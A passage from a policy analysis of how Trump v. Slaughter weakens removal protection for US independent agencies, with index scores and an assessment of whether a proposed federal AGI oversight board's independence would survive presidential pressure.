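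The majority did not define the limits of executive power. It left open whether Congress may protect judges of the tax and claims courts from removal, and it did not address lower-ranking officials or the rules on party balance. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, a 5–4 majority left the removal protection of Federal Reserve governors in place. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) describes that decision as interim.

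### Scoring a protection that courts will not enforce

The FTC's statute still contains the dismissal clause. The table applies Gilardi's codes to four of his questions about board members, scoring first the text alone and then what courts will now enforce.

| Question | FTC statute | Text alone | Dismissal recoded | Dismissal and term recoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of term | Seven years | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
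| Who appoints | President, with the Senate's consent | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Dismissal | Only for listed reasons | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Reappointment | No limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

The last column is the most accurate. Gilardi gives 0.2 to a term that lasts as long as the appointer wishes, and a commissioner's seven-year term now fits that description. The same two changes would lower the invented electricity regulator's total score from 0.66 to 0.62 and then to 0.58.

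An assessor should therefore record two codes for each clause, one for the text and one for what a court would enforce, with the date and the ruling that made them differ. The enforceable code for the FTC should stay at 0.67 until 2025 and fall to 0 in June 2026. Between those dates, when the Court was letting firings stand while the cases continued, the assessor should mark the clause as in doubt. The code for the years before 2025 should stay at 0.67 even though a lawyer might say that an unconstitutional clause was never valid. Formal independence matters because of what commissioners and ministers expect, and until 2025 a commissioner could reasonably expect a court to uphold the clause.

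Agencies now differ in whether anyone has tested their protection in court.

| Agency | Protection in the statute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Dismissal only for listed reasons | Void since June 2026 |
| National Labor Relations Board, Merit Systems Protection Board | Dismissal only for cause | An appeals court allowed dismissal at will in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review the cases |
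| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Dismissal only for cause | In doubt |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | None | Convention in doubt |
| Federal Reserve | Dismissal only for cause | Upheld for now |

When a removal clause's legal status is in doubt, the assessor can score the clause both as valid and as void, and report the range. An agency with the FTC's rules would score 0.24 to 0.56 on the four questions. FERC probably belongs near the bottom of its range, because it also writes rules and decides cases.

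The SEC poses a different problem because its statute has no dismissal clause. Justice Gorsuch notes in a concurring opinion that this had generally not prevented the agency from being independent in practice. Gilardi codes a missing rule as 0.33, which probably understated the SEC's protection before 2025 and overstates it now.

The ruling also affects comparisons of law with practice. From March 2025 to June 2026, the FTC had strong protection in law but little in practice. Lowering its legal score to reflect the ruling narrows this gap, but the FTC is no more independent in practice than it was.

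### What is left without removal protection

Datla and Revesz surveyed the statutes of American agencies for seven features that can make an agency independent. No feature, not even removal protection, was common to every agency that people call independent, and many executive agencies had some of the seven. They therefore place agencies on a scale from more to less independent instead of sorting them into two groups. Their list helps show what remains of an agency's formal independence when it loses one feature.

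| Feature | What it gives the agency | After the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Removal protection | The president needs a lawful reason to dismiss a member | Void if the agency exercises executive power |
| Fixed term | Members can outlast a president | The president can end the term early |
| Several members | No single person decides | Still law, but the president can fire members and leave seats empty |
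| Party balance | No party may hold all the seats | Still law, but the president can fire the other party's members |
| Litigation authority | The agency can go to court itself | Still law, but members who use it risk dismissal |
| Direct contact with Congress | The agency can send budgets or proposals without White House approval | Still law, with the same risk |
| Adjudication authority | The agency decides individual cases | Still law, along with rules on fair hearings |

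Sotomayor makes the point about terms and party balance in her dissent, using the FTC as her example. No party may hold more than three of the agency's five seats, but the president does not have to fill the other two. An index that awards points for each feature would record the loss of one feature in seven, although most of the others also depended on removal protection.

Rules that outsiders can enforce should hold up better. When FERC decides how much a pipeline company may charge, it must rely on the evidence in the case, and its rules forbid private contact with people who are not parties to it. A company that loses because of a call from the White House could challenge the decision in court, even if no commissioner dared to object. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, says the ruling does not affect these restrictions. Farah (2026), in *Supreme Court tees up new test of FERC's political independence*,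 also quotes Ari Peskoe of Harvard, who can imagine a president arguing that such limits on him are unconstitutional.

Congress could add more rules of this kind. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or a supermajority, before an agency can act. If a five-member commission needs four votes and the president's party has three, the president needs the support of at least one opposition member, and the commission can decide nothing if he fires both. That would deter a president who wants the commission to act from firing them, but not one who would be happy to see it idle.

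### How much power has moved

In *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, MacCarthy (2026) says he thinks the ruling was wrong but expects only a minor increase in presidential power. Some commentators expect a larger shift. He quotes the law professor Steven Vladeck, who predicts "massive ramifications", and the economist Paul Krugman, who accuses the Court of siding with "dictatorship—and chaos". MacCarthy points out that Krugman's example, the Food and Drug Administration, was never an independent agency in the American sense.

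MacCarthy mainly argues that presidents already controlled the commissions by appointing members and choosing the chair, who sets the agency's priorities. Under President Reagan, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed a rule requiring broadcasters to cover the news in a balanced way. Under President Obama it imposed net neutrality rules on internet providers, and under Trump it repealed them. Sotomayor likewise accepts that the FTC's priorities changed from one administration to the next, but concludes that presidents already had enough control.

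The events at the FTC partly support MacCarthy. When Trump fired the two Democrats, the Senate was already considering his nominee for Khan's seat. Confirmation would have given Republicans a three-to-two majority, so the firings mostly gave him control sooner. The FTC could get a high VUL with or without removal protection, because VUL counts changes of agency head after a change of government, and a new president could always choose a new chair. Counting the departures of all members is better for American commissions.

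Before the ruling, the power to appoint the chair did not give the president control over members who later disagreed with him. He could demote a chair who displeased him, but she kept her seat and vote. He can now remove her from the agency entirely, and he can also remove other members, including those he appointed. Gorsuch adds that presidents can now coordinate agencies. A company out of favour might survive an FCC investigation alone, but not one combined with a new FTC rule against its business practices and a prosecution under an SEC rule.

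Losing removal protection probably matters most in individual cases. A president could already change an agency's general policy through the chair, but a protected commissioner could refuse a request to favour one company without risking her job. Mark Christie, a former Republican chair of FERC, agrees with the ruling but asks whether the executive branch will now tell FERC how to decide a rate case. He worries that lobbyists will approach the administration instead of presenting evidence. David LaCerte, a Republican commissioner, replies that anyone who would give in for fear of dismissal probably did not deserve the job. That may be a fair standard, but removal protection was useful because it did not depend on every commissioner meeting it.

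### Firings and vacancies since the ruling

Many of the firings came before the ruling. In 2025 Trump also fired Democratic members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission and other agencies, including ones that protect workers from discrimination, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). At the start of July 2026, only two of the FTC's five seats were filled, both by members of the president's party, according to National Law Review. Nobody from the other party was left to write a public dissent, which is one way outsiders learn of political pressure.

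The ruling's first clear effect was on the Election Assistance Commission, a bipartisan body that advises states on running elections. Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission* reports that in July the president fired its two Democrats and the remaining Republican resigned. The other Republican had resigned in April, so the commission had no members left. A White House official cited the *Slaughter* decision as authority for the firings. That is a broad reading of the decision, because the commission mainly gives advice and has much less executive power than the FTC. The firings came almost 18 months after the change of government, too late to count towards VUL.

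Later in 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the dismissal of Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, according to The New Republic's *Supreme Court Gives Trump More Power Over Independent Agencies*. The Democratic FERC commissioner David Rosner, however, was still in office in late July. A few months of departures cannot settle the dispute between MacCarthy and his critics, because commissioners who yield to the administration keep their seats. A better test would be whether members from the president's own party vote against the administration's position less often than they did before 2025.

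If the other party controlled the Senate, it would be easier to distinguish the power a president gets from appointing members from the power he gets from removing them. He would need that party's consent to fill seats but could still empty them on his own. If he kept firing members and the Senate rejected his nominees, more commissions could lose their quorum.

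## Estimating whether an AGI board's legal protection would hold

The United States has no AGI board, so an assessor cannot count member departures or track a budget. The assessor can still score a proposed statute, strike out the clauses that courts would not enforce, and use other agencies' records to estimate how much protection the remaining clauses would give in practice.

### Who would decide under the proposals of 2026

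Most of the bills that politicians and companies proposed in 2026 would give power over advanced AI to officials whom the president can already dismiss at will. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, developers would need the department's permission to build or release the most advanced models. The department could also order them to disconnect, modify or disable a dangerous system.

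Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, circulated a draft bill in October. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, outside evaluators would test a developer's models and report an imminent catastrophe to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The department would have to take the evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other federal body could order a halt.

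Federal judges have life tenure, so the judge would be harder to pressure than any commissioner. But a commerce secretary who wanted the model released could present a weak case for banning it, and the president could fire a secretary who presented a strong one. The judge is therefore a better safeguard against an unjustified ban than against an unjustified release.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI considers Anthropic's draft weaker than that bill. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in January 2027.

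Some proposals include an independent board. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) notes that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing system under an "independent oversight body", an idea industry leaders endorsed before Congress in 2023. Cass Sunstein's commission would be independent in principle, though he thinks it might have to rely on a president's promise.

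Lumiere's *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* (2026) proposes a Federal AI Safety Commission in enough detail to score. The commission would certify the most capable models, and it would have seven members, fourteen-year terms and its own funding. This design resembles the Federal Reserve's, which has seven governors with fourteen-year terms and funds itself. The proposal is one person's draft, not a bill, and Lumiere calls it "a starting point for negotiation".

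### What exists instead

The federal government relies on voluntary commitments and on officials who answer to the president to oversee AI. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Courts cannot enforce it because it is voluntary.

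Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. The administration does not present it as a conventional regulator, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* describes its task as reviewing how the government learns of breaches and other incidents, and recommending better responses under existing powers. The force would score close to zero on Gilardi's index because its leaders, who include the FTC's chair, hold other government posts and report to the president.

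Article 70 of the EU's AI Act requires the national authorities that enforce the Act to use their powers independently and impartially, and requires governments to give them adequate money, staff and infrastructure. Unlike EU data protection law, the Act sets no minimum term and no grounds for dismissal, so an assessor still has to read each country's own statute. The AI Office, rather than these authorities, supervises the most capable general-purpose models. It is part of the European Commission and has no protected board of its own.

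### Scoring the proposed commission

Lumiere's outline answers only a few of the questions in Gilardi's index. To score a whole statute, suppose that Congress fills the gaps with common features of American commissions and the Federal Reserve:

- The president appoints members with the Senate's consent, can dismiss them only for cause, and cannot reappoint them.
- Members may not hold other government posts, but independence is not a condition of appointment.
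- The commission sends annual reports to the president and Congress for information only.
- Only courts can overturn its decisions.
- It lives on industry fees and controls its own budget, organisation and staffing.

The table leaves out the question on powers because more powers do not make an agency better protected. The chair gets the same score as the other members, so the first row counts twice.

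| Part of the index | Text of the statute | Dismissal and term recoded | Presidential instructions also counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair and members | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Government and parliament | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Finance and organisation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

The commission scores 0.83 on the text alone, compared with 0.60 for the invented electricity regulator on the same parts. The second column recodes the dismissal clause to 0 and the term to 0.2, as for the FTC.

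The third column assumes that members who can lose their jobs at any time will follow the president's instructions. He could then overturn their decisions and control their spending, organisation and staffing, so those questions also score 0. This mixes law with prediction, because a member could refuse and accept dismissal. But unlike the second column, it reflects the fact that most of the other protections depend on the members' job security.

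### Which clauses would survive in court

The dismissal clause would almost certainly fail. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Supreme Court's test in *Slaughter*, under which an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. A commission that refuses to let a company release a model would meet that test.

Copying the Federal Reserve's design would probably not help protect an AGI board. Just Security's *The Federal Reserve Exception to the Slaughter Rule* explains that the Court based the Fed's exemption on its descent from the First and Second Banks of the United States. A commission created in 2027 would have no such history. According to the article, a later Court might extend the exemption to other functions that need nonpartisan administration, or might narrow it until the Fed itself loses protection. Relying on an extension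 would be risky, since only one other justice fully shared Chief Justice Roberts's approach in both cases.

According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will still enforce other clauses, namely limits on how many members may come from one party and rules on staggered and fixed terms. The Senate's power to reject nominees is safe because it comes from the Constitution. Rules on quorums, evidence and hearings also look fairly secure.

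Congress could keep the dismissal protection by giving the board less power. The Court did not extend its rule to bodies that exercise no executive power. Ripon Advance's *New AI commission would be established under Obernolte’s bill* describes a bill that would create a commission in the legislative branch to study AI's economic effects and recommend laws. The president might well be unable to fire its members, but they could not stop anyone from releasing a model.

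Freedman, who leads a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, proposes in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one* that accredited private testers measure how dangerous a model is and politicians decide what to do about it. He argues that protection from dismissal was "real on paper only" because commissioners always had reasons to please the president. That is too strong, since agency heads in Western Europe stayed in office longer where statutory protection was stronger, after controlling for other influences.

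His testers would also report to a centre inside the Commerce Department, whose leaders answer to the commerce secretary. An administration could ignore the testers' findings, though it would be harder to do so quietly if the findings were public.

Wilf-Townsend calls private auditors only a partial buffer between the president and AI companies, and warns that they can depend on the firms they audit. In a study by Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors whom firms chose and paid understated pollution. Reports became more accurate when the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them better. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not affect the evaluators' independence, a weaker safeguard than a common pool.

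### What the president could do alone

Hanretty and Koop gave each country a single number of veto players, but for an American commission the number depends on what the president wants to do.

| Action | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|
| Repeal the statute or end self-funding | House, Senate and president, or two-thirds of both chambers |
| Fill a seat | President and Senate |
| Leave a seat empty | President alone |
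| Dismiss a member | President alone |
| Withhold classified information | President alone |

If the other party controls both chambers, the president needs its votes for the first two actions. The commission's statute would then be fairly safe, but the president could still dismiss its members. In a European coalition government, even dismissing a regulator may need the cabinet's agreement.

American courts currently protect companies and agency budgets better than they protect commissioners. A federal court blocked the Defense Department's measures against Anthropic in 2026, and other courts rejected the attempt to stop funding the CFPB. But the Supreme Court let Trump's dismissals of commissioners stand while their cases continued, and then ruled for him. An assessor should also use a recent rule of law score, because Hanretty and Koop averaged scores from 1998 to 2008.

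A new commission would also have no reputation or long-standing allies. The evidence on whether agencies become more independent with age is mixed, so the lack of a track record should make the estimate more uncertain and perhaps slightly lower.

The first appointments would matter most. If the board's seven fourteen-year terms are staggered so that one ends every two years, a president would normally fill only two seats in a four-year term. But all seven seats start empty, so the first president, who could be the one the law is meant to restrain, would fill them all, subject to the Senate's consent. If these first members serve initial terms of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 years, they will hold a majority until year eight.

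### What stronger protection is worth

In Hanretty and Koop's full model, actual independence rises by 1.118 when formal independence rises by 1. Raising formal independence by two standard deviations, or 0.44, therefore raises actual independence by about 0.49 (0.44 × 1.118), which is 0.6 of a standard deviation. The proposed commission's scores of 0.83 and 0.41 differ by 0.42, which is close to 0.44, so 0.49 is also a rough estimate of how much actual independence it would lose if its members had to obey the president.

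For a Western European agency that starts at the average, the same gain would lengthen its heads' typical tenure from 5.3 years to nearly seven. The share of government changes that bring a new head would fall from 9 percent to almost zero. The gain is worthwhile and covers more than half the distance between the average agency and the highest score in the sample. But a fall of 0.35 in the rule of law score, slightly less than the difference between the United Kingdom and Spain, would cancel it.

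The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.8, and individual agencies vary much more than that. The fit that Hanretty and Koop report implies that agencies' actual scores typically differ from their predicted scores by about 0.6. If two agencies are alike except that one has a statute two standard deviations stronger, that agency will be more independent in practice about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the statute had no effect.

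There are several reasons to treat 0.49 as a rough guide and not as a forecast:

- The regression cannot show that statutes cause independence, and it counts an obedient head with a long tenure as independent.
- Every agency in it is in an established Western European democracy, and none lost its dismissal protection the way American commissions did.
- The commission's scores are simple averages of Gilardi's codes, while the regression uses Hanretty and Koop's own formal independence scores.
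- Adding 0.44 to an average statute gives 0.89, close to the sample's maximum of 0.99, where there are few agencies to learn from.

### Ways around the statute

A government that wanted to control an AGI board could use the methods that worked on other regulators, as well as some specific to AI.

A president could most easily influence the board by choosing its members. In Ennser-Jedenastik's data, 35 percent of appointees to the best protected agencies had ties to a governing party. At that rate, two or three of seven members would have such ties, and a president who chose all seven could appoint more. An assessor who checked only party ties would also miss a member who had none but shared the president's view that American companies must stay ahead of China.

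The board's budget could become inadequate even if nobody cut it, so a president could weaken the board just by opposing higher fees. Suppose the board has a fixed income of $200 million and spends $80 million of it on computing power for testing models. If the computing power needed for tests doubles every year while its unit price falls by 30 percent, the cost rises by 40 percent a year. After three years the same programme would cost about $220 million, more than the board's whole income.

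The board would also need access to the models, including versions that companies use internally before release. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations told Senate leaders in a letter that voluntary arrangements give only as much access as companies allow (ARI 2026). If the board tested models on government computers, officials elsewhere could delay its work by giving other jobs priority.

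Classified information is harder to replace, because the executive branch decides who may see it. Wilf-Townsend worries that the government could declare a model unfit for release on secret evidence that nobody can check. The government could also tell the board that national security requires a release. Board members without security clearances could not judge either claim. The official who leads the current federal effort also oversees the intelligence agencies.

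A president could also bypass the board. In June 2026, as Wilf-Townsend recounts, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, which in practice forced the company to withdraw them entirely. The government had reason to worry about cyberattacks, but it published no standard for the decision. If a board had certified those models, the order would have overridden it. A president could also direct the military to use a model that the board had refused to certify for commercial release, unless the statute clearly covered government use.

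Executive Order 14409 already rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The order could not cancel a licensing requirement that Congress enacted later. But as Brookings notes, presidents usually enforce executive orders by dismissing officials or threatening to. Board members who serve at will would therefore find it hard to refuse an order to send every draft decision to the White House.

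Empty seats could be either a threat or a safeguard, depending on what happens when the board cannot act. If companies may release models unless the board objects, a president who wants releases can leave the board without a quorum. If releases need the board's approval, the lack of a quorum blocks them, just as it held up pipelines at FERC in 2017.

The Sanders and Casar bill uses the stricter default: it would pause advanced AI development until the new department is fully staffed and has made its safety rules. This would give a president who favours development a reason to staff the department, but also a reason to choose people who will approve everything.

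### Whether ordinary regulators are a fair guide

High stakes give a government more reason to take control. In the power station example, a minister gained €20 million a year for customers by breaking the promise. A government that overruled an AGI board might gain economic growth, a military advantage over a rival state, or tools for staying in power. The prospect of staying in power would especially weaken the board's protection, because governments respect independent agencies partly for fear of what their successors will do. A government that expected AGI to keep it in office would have little reason to fear its successors.

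High stakes also attract defenders. Groups as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies signed ARI's letter, which asks the government to set and enforce mandatory standards. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill. The dismissal of an AGI board would be front-page news around the world, while few people would notice the early removal of a food safety regulator.

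These defenders might be quicker to defend board decisions they like than the board's independence. Groups that fear dangerous models would protest if a president dismissed members for blocking one, but perhaps not if he dismissed them for approving one. Companies that want a model released would do the reverse. A board that displeased both could have few defenders, and would then need its legal protection most.

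The Federal Reserve is the most encouraging comparison. It is powerful, and presidents have strong reasons to want control of it, yet its dismissal protection survived the ruling that ended the FTC's. Justice Kavanaugh warned that even temporary uncertainty about the Fed's status could cause turmoil in the world's economies. Investors respond to interference with a central bank within hours by selling the currency or government bonds. They would not react as quickly and clearly to interference with an AGI board unless they came to see the board as a condition for trusting AI companies. Even a market reaction may not stop interference, since Turkey's president kept dismissing central bank governors as the currency fell.

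Western European experience cannot show which of the two effects would be stronger for an AGI board. Hanretty and Koop found that the heads of politically salient agencies left no more often than other agency heads, which might suggest that the two effects cancel out. But the agencies they studied regulated sectors ranging from telecommunications to food safety. None controlled a capability comparable to AGI, and none had heads whose main job was to restrain the government's own use of a technology.

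The chance that the proposed American commission's legal protection would hold is probably low. The protection would probably be enough when the president had only a mild interest in a decision, but probably not when he was determined to release a particular model, because he could lawfully dismiss the members who refused. The same statute would deserve more confidence in a country where courts still enforce dismissal clauses and where removing a regulator requires several parties to agree.

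### What to publish from the first day

A board that records from the start how it is treated can compare later events with that baseline. The thresholds below are judgements for a seven-member board, and for most of them, a crossing should lead to an investigation before a verdict.

| Publish | Alarming reading |
|---|---|
| Each member's departure date, legal end of term, stated reason and next job | Two early exits in a year, or one soon after a decision the president opposed |
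| Date of each vacancy and nomination | A seat empty for six months without a nominee, or the loss of a quorum |
| Members' party ties and career histories | A majority with ties to the governing party |
| Money and computing power requested, received and used | A fall of a quarter in real resources per model tested, without similar cuts elsewhere |
| Days between asking for a model and getting access | A release before the board has finished its tests |
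| Requests for security clearances and classified evidence | A request unanswered for 90 days while a decision depends on it |
| Contacts with the White House, ministers and companies about pending cases | Any contact that the board failed to record |
| Decisions, dissents and the government's stated position | No disagreement with the government over many decisions |
| Models that the government uses or blocks against the board's decision | A single case without a published legal basis |

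Chance can explain some of these readings. If each member of a seven-person board has a 5 percent chance of leaving early in any year for private reasons, two or more will leave early in about 4 percent of years. At least one will leave early in about 30 percent of years, so a single early exit is much weaker evidence.

The record of decisions matters most, because an obedient board would pass the tests on departures, vacancies and money. If an independent board would disagree with the government in a fifth of its cases, the chance of it never disagreeing in 15 cases would be about 3.5 percent (0.8¹⁵), assuming the decisions are statistically independent. A board might also never disagree because the government has good judgement or because companies withdraw weak applications early, so an assessor who finds no disagreement should interview the staff who prepared the cases. The assessor could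 also survey staff anonymously each year about pressure from the White House.

Another body should also publish the AGI board's records, since a president who replaces the board's members can end its reports. Much of the evidence on the CFPB came from its inspector general and from Congress's audit office. The audit office would be a good place to keep the board's records because it belongs to the legislative branch. The law should set a date for each report so that people can tell immediately when one is missing.
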